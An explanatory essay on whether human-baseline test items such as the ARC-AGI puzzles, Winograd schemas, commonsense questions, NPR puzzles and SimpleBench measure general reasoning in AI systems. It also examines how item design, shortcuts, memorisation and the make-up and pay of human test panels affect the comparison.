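# Human-baseline test items and whether they measure general reasoning in AI systems

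## What a human-baseline test item is and what it is supposed to show

A human-baseline test item is a question, puzzle or game that ordinary people have shown they can solve, and that researchers then give to an AI system to see whether it can too. One example comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1), a collection of 1,000 visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids. In the first grid of each pair, a red shape stands apart from a blue one, and in the second, the red shape has moved until the two touch. The solver then gets the first grid of a new pair and has to draw the second. The puzzle contains no words, and nobody states the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the series, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle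 in this collection.

People draw broad conclusions about AI from puzzles like these. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in the Scientific American interview *AI's Achilles Heel* that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's) has not arrived as long as anyone can still find problems that humans solve and AI does not. When OpenAI's o1 and o3 models made progress on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, the foundation took it as the first sign of fluid intelligence, the capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, in a leading AI system. Kamradt does not claim that a system that solves ARC-AGI-1 is an AGI, because the puzzles cover a confined domain.

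An item is a question, puzzle or game that is scored on its own (ARC's term is "task", or "environment" for a game). An item's solve rate is the share of those attempting it who get it right. A human baseline is a measured level of human performance on the same items an AI system is given, used as the reference for the system's score. It can be an average score or another measure, such as the number of moves in ARC-AGI-3's games.

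A narrow cue is a feature of a test item that points to the right answer without the reasoning the item was meant to test. *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (Davis, 2015) gives the example of a test with many questions about absurd scenarios, such as whether one can fold a watermelon, where the answer is always that it is impossible. A program would soon learn this pattern, or its designer would notice it, and the program could then answer every such question correctly without knowing anything about watermelons.

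A test score supports a claim about an ability only to the degree that the test measures that ability, which is called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses intelligence as an example. Researchers can't measure intelligence directly, so they choose tasks to stand in for it, and if they choose badly, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. In the paper's review of 445 tests for language models, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity and 32.4% compared the models with a human baseline.

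### Why the items are easy for people

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote his essay largely to explain why exams written for people work poorly as tests of AI systems. Such exams are designed to tell people apart, so they contain much that is hard for people and trivial for a computer, such as the meaning of technical terms. A question in the New York State science exam for ten-year-olds asks for the name of the movement of soil by wind or water, and in 2015 a web search for the phrase already returned dozens of pages with the answer, erosion. Examiners also have no reason to ask about things every person knows. Davis thought that AI systems lacked exactly this knowledge, and he proposed questions that a child could answer to expose the gap. One says that Sally's favourite cow died yesterday and asks when it will probably be alive again, with options from tomorrow to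 never.

His second reason was fairness. A test that is hard for people may demand something of the machine that no human could do either. Kamradt gives a different reason. He told Scientific American that other organisations build ever harder problems at doctoral level and beyond, but that nobody needs convincing that AI beats most people at those. Missing expert knowledge also cannot explain a failure on an item that needs no expertise.

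An item that was easy for people and hard for machines in 2015 is still easy for people, but it may no longer be hard for machines. A decade after Davis, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, full marks for common sense, a category that included questions like what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete. Davis's items also differ from Chollet's because they draw on knowledge of the world. Answering the question about the cow takes such knowledge, which a system might have picked up from text. Chollet tried to exclude acquired knowledge altogether, so that his items would test little but reasoning.

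### The format of the ARC-AGI series

An ARC-AGI-1 item starts with a few demonstrations, 3.3 on average, each pairing an input grid with the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver must then build the output for a test input, usually only one, choosing its height, its width and the colour of every cell. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells and use ten colours. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, allowed three tries at each test input and counted only an exact match. The puzzles presuppose what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a short list of assumptions that humans may be born with: objects hold together and persist, some things pursue goals, small quantities can be counted and compared, and shapes have insides, outsides and symmetries. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, kept the format for the second generation, which appeared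 in March 2025. They made the puzzles harder by having several rules interact or by chaining steps so that each depends on the previous result, and people needed 2.7 minutes on average.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the paired grids with turn-based games on a 64×64 grid with 16 colours. Each game has a series of levels. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and holds back 110 for testing. A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. At launch the leading systems scored below 1%, but newer ones scored higher within months.

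### What general reasoning means

General reasoning is, loosely, the ability to solve new problems of many kinds without having been prepared for them. How much a human-baseline item can reveal about this ability depends on the precise definition, and at least three traditions define general reasoning differently.

For Chollet, skill at a task says little by itself. A person who plays chess well was not born knowing chess and must have learned it, so the skill is good evidence of an ability to learn. A chess program may have got there because engineers wrote the strategy in, or because it trained on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. His extreme case is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one it has stored. With enough stored situations the table could master any video game, and it would still be a table. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency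 with which a system acquires new skills. Put into words, his formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected (generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))]

Value is the weight one gives a task, and skill is the level of performance the system has to reach. Generalization difficulty measures how far the test situations go beyond what the training prepared the system for. Priors are the information about the task that the system starts with, and experience is the information it gains while learning. All else being equal, a system that needs twice the priors and experience to reach the same skill gets half the credit. The expectation counts only courses of training that end in sufficient skill, which penalises a learner that succeeds only occasionally.

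ARC measures this quantity only roughly. Chollet said in 2019 that he had no number for the generalization difficulty of his puzzles, and a right-or-wrong mark does not record how much preparation went into the answer. Critics have also questioned the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficient skill acquisition as a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the definition could become so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle that the test measures aptitude for those puzzles.

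Psychologists derived their notion of general intelligence from test scores. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on seemingly unrelated ones, and he proposed a common factor behind the scores, which he called *g*. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) calls the dominant framework, *g* sits above broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and memory, which in turn sit above dozens of narrow ones. Chollet compares *g* to physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and sit-ups would correlate across people, and one could extract a fitness factor from them, but that factor would be general only within the range of things humans do, so a very fit person still could not survive on Venus.

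On this view, a single item is a good measure of *g* if the people who solve it also tend to do well on many other tests. Since *g* describes how scores vary together in a population, applying it to machines would require scores from many systems on many tests, and the abilities that correlate in people might not correlate in machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate over general intelligence has largely ignored the research on human testing.

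Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception. They define an AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they turn the broad abilities from the psychologists' pyramid into a checklist to test for it. Ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, visual processing and speed, count for 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with no points for storing new long-term memories. "On-the-spot reasoning" is one of the ten abilities, and finding a rule from examples is one of its five parts. Under this definition, a perfect result on ARC-AGI-1 could raise the total by only a few points. Chollet would leave out abilities such as reading and writing, because people acquire them through experience and they are hard to tell apart from skills.

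### From a solved item to a claim about a system

The reasoning behind human-baseline items, which their makers seldom write out in full, has four steps:

1. Most people solve the item without preparation.
2. They do so by general reasoning.
3. There is no easier route to the answer.
4. So a system that solves the item reasons generally, and a system that fails it does not.

The claim that most people solve the item is the easiest to check, and the published evidence for it is weaker than the wording suggests. The ARC Prize Foundation had ten people try each ARC-AGI-3 game and considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. Kamradt reports that the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2. All of these items are solvable by people, but only some are solved by most people.

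How people solve an item is harder to establish, because no one observes their reasoning. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between participants' performance on ARC-AGI-2 and their self-reported occupation or experience with programming, mathematics and puzzles. They infer that the puzzles call on general problem-solving. The finding is some evidence that the puzzles don't require specialist training, but it doesn't show that people who do well on ARC also do well on other reasoning tests. In 2019, Chollet listed the lack of evidence for ARC's validity as one of its weaknesses.

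The conclusion combines two inferences that can fail independently. Inferring general reasoning from a pass requires knowing that nothing else would have produced the answer. The fact that people solve the item by reasoning shows that reasoning is sufficient, but the inference requires it to be necessary. For example, researchers in the 1970s expected that a machine would need humanlike planning and learning to play chess well, but a search program later played well without either.

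ARC-AGI-1 had the same problem in its first public competition, in 2020. The best entry solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by trying combinations of ready-made grid operations until one fitted the demonstrations. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half the hidden set might be solvable by brute force. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers, knowingly or not, have trained recent models on so many ARC-like puzzles that the models have little left to work out during the test. *PotARCin* (2026) raises the question of whether a system that draws the right grid has learned the rule, meaning that it can apply the rule again to closely related grids.

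A failure is informative only if a system that reasons generally would solve the item as presented. Anything besides reasoning that people bring to the item without noticing weakens this inference. Davis included questions about the human body, such as whether you can see your hand when you hold it behind your head, and admitted that people have an unfair advantage there. Chollet made a similar allowance for systems that lack the innate knowledge his puzzles presuppose. Easier routes to the answer do not weaken the inference, since a system that failed evidently did not find one. Failure on a single item is still weak evidence, because the average person misses about a third of ARC-AGI-2. The inference needs a set of items and a clear gap between the system's score and the human one.

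Kamradt's claim about AGI avoids this difficulty, but only because it is not a claim about reasoning. If AGI means that there are no problems left that people can solve and AI cannot, then any such problem shows that AGI has not been reached, even if the AI fails only because it perceives images poorly.

On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness, the software around a model during a test, built by a team at Duke University. On another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The ARC Prize Foundation reads this as proof that the model can perceive the grids well enough and that the harness contributed a strategy devised by people, and it keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard. This policy strengthens the inference from a pass, since human strategy can contribute less to the score. But it weakens the inference from a failure,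 because the Duke harness also let the model run code to look up its own earlier moves, and a model that fails without that help may be short of memory.

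## Writing an item that people can solve and shortcuts cannot

The writer of a test item can partly control whether it allows a shortcut to the answer and whether it requires anything besides reasoning. A test about pronouns shows how.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed an alternative in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). Their test consists of questions about sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." English speakers asked which object is too big pick the trophy at once. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase.

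They called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had used one as an example in the early 1970s. Every schema mentions two parties of the same kind, such as two women or two objects, and contains a pronoun that could refer to either. The solver has to say which. Replacing one special word with an alternate changes the answer, but the sentence still makes sense.

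The swap defeats any shortcut that relies on what the two versions have in common. In ordinary text, for instance, an ambiguous pronoun refers to the subject of the preceding sentence more often than to the object. A program that always picks the subject gets the trophy sentence right with "big" and wrong with "small". Each solver sees only one version, chosen at random, so over many schemas the program answers about half correctly, as it would by guessing.

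The special word itself can also give away the answer. Levesque and colleagues give a schema in which some women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant or, in the other version, carcinogenic. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can match the word to the party and ignore the rest of the sentence. Linguists call such limits on which words go together selectional restrictions. In a subtler case, a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast or, in the other version, so slow. Both vehicles can go fast, but text about racecars mentions speed far more often, so a program could guess the answer by counting words. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck removes most of the hint. In schemas about people, using random first names has the same effect.

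The three authors ended up with these criteria:

- A human reader resolves the sentence easily, ideally without noticing that it was ambiguous.
- Simple techniques such as selectional restrictions do not solve it.
- It is "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text reliably gives the answer.

Checks on whether a schema was Google-proof were rough. *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, an online list to which Davis contributed most of the items, records a few attempts. In one schema, Joe's uncle can still beat him at tennis even though "he" is 30 years older (or, in the other version, younger). Uncles tend to be old, so the word "uncle" might give away the answer. A Google search in 2011 returned 14.5 million pages for "uncle older" and 9.6 million for "uncle younger", but "older" alone was almost four times as common as "younger", so "uncle" was not particularly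 associated with age. The collection warns that page counts are notoriously unreliable.

Grammar can also contain cues. People expect "she" to mean Sally in "Sally frightened Mary because she" and Mary in "Sally loves Mary because she". If a bias like this favoured the right answer in both versions of a schema, a program could beat chance without any knowledge of the world, and the schema would be invalid.

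These precautions cover only the cues that somebody thought of. In Winograd's original example, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it. Levesque and colleagues considered it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words could flip the answer. Language models trained on large amounts of text later solved most such schemas. A writer can rule out simple word counts by inspection, but has no comparable way to rule out the other patterns a large model might have learned.

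### A single defensible answer

An answer can be obvious without being the only possible one. A small trophy might not "fit" a large suitcase in the way that a large shoe does not fit a small foot. Levesque and colleagues allow far-fetched readings like this because an untrained reader would never think of them.

They are stricter where both readings are natural. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner of the competition", Bill has clearly won. The schema needs an alternate word that makes Frank the winner, but "pleased" fails because Frank could be pleased about his own victory or Bill's. In the repaired version, Bill is a longtime rival whose news leaves Frank feeling either "vindicated" or "crushed". This removes the ambiguity, but they concede in a footnote that the vocabulary may now be too rich.

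Automatic marking makes the requirement stricter. Anderson, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, built a test from the weekly listener puzzles of the American radio network NPR. They left out a puzzle that asked for four rhyming four-letter words with four different vowels. "Herd, bird, word, curd" is one solution, but others exist, and 1,500 listeners had sent in correct answers. A person could have marked any of them, but the program that marks the test looks for the expected words and would have counted a different correct answer as wrong.

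### Knowledge that everyone tested shares

In another schema, a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel or, in the other version, styrofoam. This is trivial for adults who know what styrofoam is, but someone who has heard the word only a few times may get it wrong even if their reasoning is sound. The sentence about a man who couldn't lift his son because "he" was so weak, or so heavy, doesn't have this problem. Levesque and colleagues suggested publishing all the words in a test beforehand, about 500 for a test of 50 questions, so that unfamiliar vocabulary wouldn't affect the results.

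What counts as shared knowledge depends on the population. The NPR puzzles are written for English-speaking adults who grew up in the United States. In one, solvers must find a common greeting used in another country and rearrange its letters to spell the capital of a neighbouring country (the answer is "ni hao", which gives Hanoi). Anderson and colleagues had to specify that "another" meant a country other than the United States, and they added the year to puzzles that mentioned "last year". Listeners at home didn't need these additions, and if a model had failed only because they were missing, the failure would not have been evidence about its reasoning.

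Davis took the opposite approach to common knowledge in the 2015 essay with the watermelon and the dead cow: he made it the target. His basic questions cover what any ten-year-old in a developed country knows and what no school teaches because it is too obvious. He wanted the difficulty to come from this knowledge and from reasoning with it, and as little as possible from language or pictures. He looked for kinds of question whose answers nobody would have bothered to write down. The main ones are:

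| Category | Example | What the solver has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A farmer who owned a dozen horses died more than 200 years ago. Are any of them still alive? | The horses lived at the same time as their owner, and horses do not live for 200 years |
| Causation | Two books differ only in the colour of their covers. What happens to the black one if you tear a page out of the white one? | Nothing connects the two books |
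| Impossible and pointless scenarios | Can you get a tomato inside a whole watermelon without cutting or breaking the watermelon? | There is no way in |
| The human body | How long will it take a person to regrow a finger that they have cut off? | Fingers do not grow back, although colds do get better |
| Sets of objects | Someone shakes a closed jar with a few peanuts in it and puts it back on the table. Where are the peanuts? | The lid keeps them in, however many there are |

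Davis balanced his questions in much the same way as a Winograd schema. He asked about getting a tomato inside a watermelon and also about putting one on top, which is possible but so pointless that no web page would mention it. The peanut question has a second version in which the peanuts start on the table, which changes the answer even though the jar, the lid and the shaking stay the same. A program that had only learned to associate peanuts with jars would get one of the two wrong.

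The categories were Davis's forecast of which facts would be missing from text and from the AI systems of 2015. He said he would not be very surprised if programs could answer questions like the one about the horses within ten years. He admitted that he could not vouch for each question as he could for a Winograd schema, because his format was much looser.

### Novelty

Even a clear question that draws only on common knowledge is of little use if the solver has seen it before. Levesque and colleagues called the schemas Google-proof on the assumption that nobody had posted the answers, and they planned to test machines on a hidden set. The NPR puzzles don't meet this requirement, because Anderson and colleagues took them from thirteen years of programme transcripts on the web, where anyone training a model could also find them.

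A new item that resembles a famous one can also mislead models. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes "unpuzzles", which are well-known logic and mathematics puzzles altered to make them trivial. Models that did very well on the originals tended to fail the trivial versions, and their errors suggested that they were remembering the originals. They failed even when they could solve a differently worded problem that required the same logic, so their difficulty was in recognising which problem they had been given.

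*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) similarly compared models with people, using both genuine riddles and versions with the trick removed, which still sounded like riddles but needed only a literal reading. The models did better than people on the genuine riddles but worse on the altered ones. High scores on the genuine riddles may therefore depend a good deal on memory.

If an item resembles a well-known puzzle, a system may pass by recalling the answer or fail by recalling the wrong one. Such a failure is a real weakness, which people share to a lesser degree, but it does not show that the system lacks the logic the item was meant to test. A new setting is better than a twist on an old puzzle for measuring that logic.

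### Guessing

Guessing gives the right answer to a Winograd schema half the time, so a single schema provides very little evidence. Levesque and colleagues thought 50 would be enough. Someone guessing would get 25 right on average, and would get 45 or more about twice in a billion attempts.

Each ARC puzzle guards against guessing because the solver has to draw the answer, and even a 3×3 grid in ten colours can be filled in a billion ways. Games are more vulnerable to guessing, because a lucky sequence of moves may win a level for a player who has understood nothing about it. ARC-AGI-3 therefore had to measure how often that happens.

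### ARC-AGI-3's rules as a checklist

The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own small game studio for ARC-AGI-3, and found that coming up with ideas was often harder than programming them. Its rules, as *ARC-AGI-3* lists them, cover most of the requirements above:

- A game may presuppose only Core Knowledge, which here includes intuitive physics such as gravity, momentum and bouncing.
- It contains no letters or numbers, no recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, and no cultural conventions such as green for "go".
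- It combines several mechanics. The studio regards a game that takes one mechanic and just makes it bigger or harder as bad design.
- It differs from existing video games and from the other games in the set.
- A player who presses buttons at random wins a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes do not help. The foundation keeps each game's informal name private because it might hint at the goal, and identifies the game publicly by a four-character code.

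A game that requires several mechanics is harder to finish with a single discovery. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones, so a system that stumbled on a trick in the first level should get stuck soon after.

To apply the limit on random play, the studio's software represents each level as a network of game states linked by actions, then calculates or bounds the chance that random actions win. The first level of each game is exempt. In one published game, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries. The designers accept this because the first level has to teach the controls without instructions, and they give it the least weight in the score.

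Random play is a weak baseline, however. A program that records where it has been and tries each action in turn explores far more, even though it understands the goal no better. The two leading entries in the summer 2025 preview contest both used informed search, exploring as many actions as possible to find a win, and the better one scored 12.58%. The rule excludes wins by blind luck but not by systematic search, which the scoring discourages by penalising extra moves.

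To apply the novelty rule, the designers ask whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games are probably too similar. Suppose each game takes a program of 1,000 lines. The pair fails if one program of 1,000 lines or fewer can solve both. Two games that shared 60% of their logic would pass, because a joint program would need about 1,400 lines (600 shared, and 400 for each game). The test therefore catches only near-copies, so a system trained on one game could still apply much of what it learned to another. It also compares the games only with each other, so it doesn't measure their resemblance to existing video games.

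### The ice cubes in the frying pan

Some items meet most of these requirements, but it is still unclear what they measure. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* introduces a multiple-choice test of more than 200 questions, ten of them public. In one question, which Weights & Biases reproduces with its answer, Beth puts four whole ice cubes into a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She puts in an average of five cubes per minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? The options are 30, 0, 20, 10, 11 and 5.

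Treated as a school arithmetic exercise, the question implies that 20 cubes went into the pan, an average of five per minute over four minutes, and that 11 of them went in during the third minute. Both numbers are among the answer options, but the correct answer is 0 because ice melts in a hot pan.

This arguably tests physical reasoning, because the solver has to infer from the egg that the pan is hot and then work out what happens to the ice. Freethink, an online magazine, similarly describes SimpleBench's questions as exposing failures to understand space, time and social situations.

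But a system that answers 20 almost certainly has the knowledge that ice melts. It failed to recognize that this knowledge mattered in a question that looks entirely like arithmetic. Recognizing this is arguably part of general reasoning, though not specifically physical reasoning, and a solver who expects a trick has a large advantage. SimpleBench includes "trick questions" in its description of the test.

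The physics is also uncertain, because the last 11 cubes have had only a minute in the pan. At 25 grams each, they need about 90 kilojoules to melt completely. Melting them in a minute would take a steady 1.5 kilowatts going into the ice, roughly the full output of a large electric hob ring. Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions* gives the answer as 0 with the explanation "They likely melted". The answer is safer if a cube stops being "whole" as soon as it starts to melt, but then it depends heavily on how people interpret that word.

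A matching question would help to tell alertness apart from everyday physics. If Beth put glass marbles in the pan instead of ice cubes, the correct answer would be 20. Someone who thinks about what happens in the pan would answer 0 for the ice and 20 for the marbles. Someone who does the sum without thinking would answer 20 both times, and someone who has only learned that the arithmetic in these questions is a decoy would get the marbles wrong. Without the marble question, the ice-cube question mainly tests alertness, with some everyday physics behind it. Claude Fable, the top model on SimpleBench's list, is now within two points of the human baseline.

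### Questions that are hard to solve but easy to check

The NPR puzzles need answers that most people can check, even if most people can't find them. In one, listeners had to find a familiar five-letter word of two syllables that becomes a familiar three-syllable word when its middle letter is replaced by the one before it in the alphabet. The answer is "alpha" and "aloha", which anybody can confirm within seconds once it is revealed. Listeners have about five days to solve a puzzle, and 370 sent in the right answer to this one. The programme may have four million listeners, but nobody knows how many try the puzzles, so the solve rate is unknown.

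Anderson and colleagues chose such puzzles as an alternative to doctoral-level tests, on which most people cannot tell whether a model is right or where it went wrong. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored highest on their nearly 600 puzzles, with 59%, while DeepSeek R1 scored 35%, although the two were about level on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. On the "alpha" puzzle, R1 wrote that it was giving up and then offered "penne" and "penné", an answer anyone can see is wrong without a human baseline.

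Most listeners also fail to find the answer, so failure does not distinguish a model from them. A model can also succeed by search. Davis warned against brain-teasers because a person needs a clever idea to avoid a tedious calculation, while a computer can just do the calculation. A short program with a pronouncing dictionary could solve the "alpha" puzzle by trying every five-letter word.

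## Testing people: who takes the items and under what conditions

To measure a solve rate, researchers have to give the item to a known group of people, called a panel, under chosen conditions. Nobody has done this for the NPR puzzles. These choices can change the result a great deal. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of solving a puzzle at each try. If the rules allow one try, the solve rate is 60%. If they allow three, it rises to 94%, assuming the tries are independent. In practice they may not be, because someone who has misunderstood a puzzle tends to keep misunderstanding it. Time limits, pay, tools and the rules for discarding results also matter, and readers can't tell what any of them were from the final percentage alone.

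Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance. They offer recommendations and a checklist for running and reporting baselines.

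*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a separate standard for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models, suggests what readers need to know about a human baseline. Under the standard, reports should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and any differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

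In a neighbouring field, where researchers pay people to judge model-written text, they often report too little about the judges. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that 77% of the papers it reviewed gave the number of judges, but information about who the judges were was usually missing or incomplete. These people evaluate models' output rather than take the same test as the models, so the figures are only a rough guide to reporting on human baselines.

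### Whom the panel represents

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a standard panel in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. The panel would be a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school degree. They want a broad sample to cover the full range of human ability. They restrict it to educated adults because real-world situations call for knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, typically with the help of schooling. People and AI systems would get the same instructions, worked examples (if any), response format and access to external tools. A system's result would be the percentage of the panel it outperforms.

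Testing only adults with a secondary education leaves out children and adults who left school early, which probably raises the baseline. This is easier to justify for Burnell and colleagues' tests of ten broad faculties, some of which will depend on things people learn at school, than for ARC's puzzles or Davis's questions, which are not supposed to depend on schooling. If adults without a secondary education did much worse on the puzzles or questions, that would suggest the items require more than their designers intended, but researchers could not discover this from a panel that excludes these adults.

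Burnell and colleagues also don't specify how large the sample should be, which country's population it should represent, how much time people should get or what they should earn. Sample size matters most at the top of the scale. They describe a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty as matching almost anyone in the sample, but in a panel of 100 only about one person scores above that level, so the system's percentile depends on who happened to take part. They warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full scope of human abilities.

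The rule about tools is hard to apply. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI system together with any tools its developer has built in, and they acknowledge that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If the built-in tools include a way to run code, a panel with pencil and paper isn't working under the same conditions. Giving everyone a programming environment would make the tools more equal, but most of the panel couldn't use it.

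Researchers often test the people they can reach. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that leading models can complete without writing out their reasoning. Where no human times existed, its researchers collected them from people in their own professional networks. These people made 733 attempts and succeeded in 495, or 67.5%. The records contain 31 entries for participants and task sessions, but the two data sources shared no identifier, so the researchers couldn't say how many different people took part. People recruited this way are unlikely to be typical adults. That matters less if the aim is to measure how long a competent person needs, and *Think Fast* used times only from correct attempts.

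A few untrained people who solve a puzzle, wherever they live, are enough to show that people can solve it without training, but showing that most people can solve it requires a representative sample. The ARC Prize Foundation mainly makes the first kind of claim about ARC-AGI-3, and its testing is better suited to that kind.

### The ARC-AGI-3 sessions

The foundation first collected human data in the summer of 2025, when it put three preview games online for anyone to play. It wanted to compare people's first run at a game with an AI system's first run, because later runs partly measure memory. But as ARC Prize explained that August, some players might have tried a game anonymously before logging in, so it couldn't be sure that a recorded first run was actually the player's first. It decided to test people in person instead of using the online data for scoring.

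The sessions took place at a testing centre in San Francisco on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation had tested hundreds of people at a time, with two or three months between rounds. The smaller, more frequent sessions let game designers learn sooner where players got stuck. The participants were members of the public with varied educational and professional backgrounds, and the foundation did not select them for any special skill.

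Each participant had 90 minutes to work through a series of candidate games. Staff prompted them to finish a game after 20 minutes, and the game ended after 30. They had one attempt per game. They could restart the current level at any time but could not return to a completed one. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that participants earned $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game solved.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 14 April 2026, adds that nobody mentioned the foundation or AI testing to the participants. This made them less likely to connect the games with anything they had read, or to treat the session as a contest against machines. They learned only which controls a game used, which the foundation considers the same information that AI systems get. Other conditions were less equal. For example, people worked under time pressure, whereas the foundation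 stops an AI system on a level once it has used five times as many actions as the median person.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. The version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated 20 April, six days later, reports 486, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Neither document explains the difference. The smaller figure may leave out sessions that the foundation discarded, or it may be an older count.

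The number of people per game matters more, and it is less certain than the figure of exactly ten in *ARC-AGI-3* suggests. In the data for the 25 public games, 10 to 15 people played each game, except for one that 54 people played. Across all the candidate games, the totals average only seven attempts per game and six per person, although participants reportedly completed about nine games in a session. This may be partly because the foundation counts a play as an attempt only if it lasts more than 30 actions, so someone who gives up after a few key presses isn't counted as having failed the game. The designers may also have withdrawn some candidate games before ten people had played them.

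With panels this small, the solve rate of a single game is very imprecise. If five people out of ten finish a game, the share of the wider population who would finish it could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76% (a 95% interval). This range assumes a random sample, but the panel members were people who lived near San Francisco and were free on a weekday. ARC Prize describes each group of ten or so as "a small uncontrolled panel". These limits would seriously weaken a claim about how many people can finish a game, but they matter little for the claim that untrained people can finish every game, for which the foundation requires two solvers.

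The time limits seem to have mattered less than people's patience. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, far short of the 20 minutes allowed, while the median successful one lasted 8.1 minutes. Some players who failed may have run out of session time, and others may have correctly judged that they were getting nowhere. But some would probably have finished the game if they had kept going, in which case the solve rates understate what people can do and partly measure how long they are willing to try.

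### What a bonus for each solved game does

The bonus was meant to keep people trying, but it also gave them a reason to give up on hard games. Suppose a player is stuck and thinks another 15 minutes would give them a 20% chance of finishing. With a $5 bonus per game, those minutes are worth $1 on average. If the player instead spends them on two easier games, with a 60% chance of solving each, they are worth $6.

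Participants received a fee of at least $115, and solving all nine games in an average session would have earned them only $45 more. Still, a few people raced through the games, often abandoning harder ones to attempt more of the easier ones. The foundation excluded their sessions from the analysis and said they had misinterpreted the incentive. But they may have understood it correctly, since every game paid the same regardless of difficulty.

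Excluding these sessions raises the measured solve rate of hard games. If four out of ten people finish a game and two of the six who fail had hurried past it, excluding those two raises the rate from 40% to 50%. There is a good argument for excluding them if the baseline is supposed to show what people can do when they try. Models get similar treatment. The foundation's launch leaderboard included Opus 4.6 at its "Max" setting and GPT 5.4 at "High".

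It is hard to tell who wasn't trying. A person who gives up after three minutes may be careless or may have no idea what to do, and their recorded moves can look much the same either way. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the excluded group as "a small subset" and gives no cut-off for low effort. A rule fixed before testing, such as a minimum time per game, would prevent researchers from discarding people because they had failed.

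Removing the reason for skipping games would be better still. If each participant had a fixed list of games and a fixed amount of time for each, giving up early on one would not leave more time for an easier one. Paying more for harder games would work less well, because the testing is partly meant to find out which games are hard. A flat fee would also remove the reason for skipping, but people would earn nothing extra by persisting with a frustrating game.

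### Nine people and the SimpleBench baseline

SimpleBench, the test with the ice cubes in the frying pan, has a far smaller human study. In September 2024, it was advertised as a test on which English-speaking humans could score "90%+" while leading models got less than 50%. The measured human baseline later posted on its site was 83.7%, the average score of nine people.

The *SimpleBench* page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls this baseline provisional and notes that the nine answered only some of the 213 questions. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the maker of an AI web browser, describes the nine as native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, each of whom answered 25 randomly selected questions. That makes 225 answers, or about one per question. The study therefore provides an average for the whole test but can't show which questions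 people find easy, because a question that nearly everyone gets wrong would look the same as one that a single participant misread.

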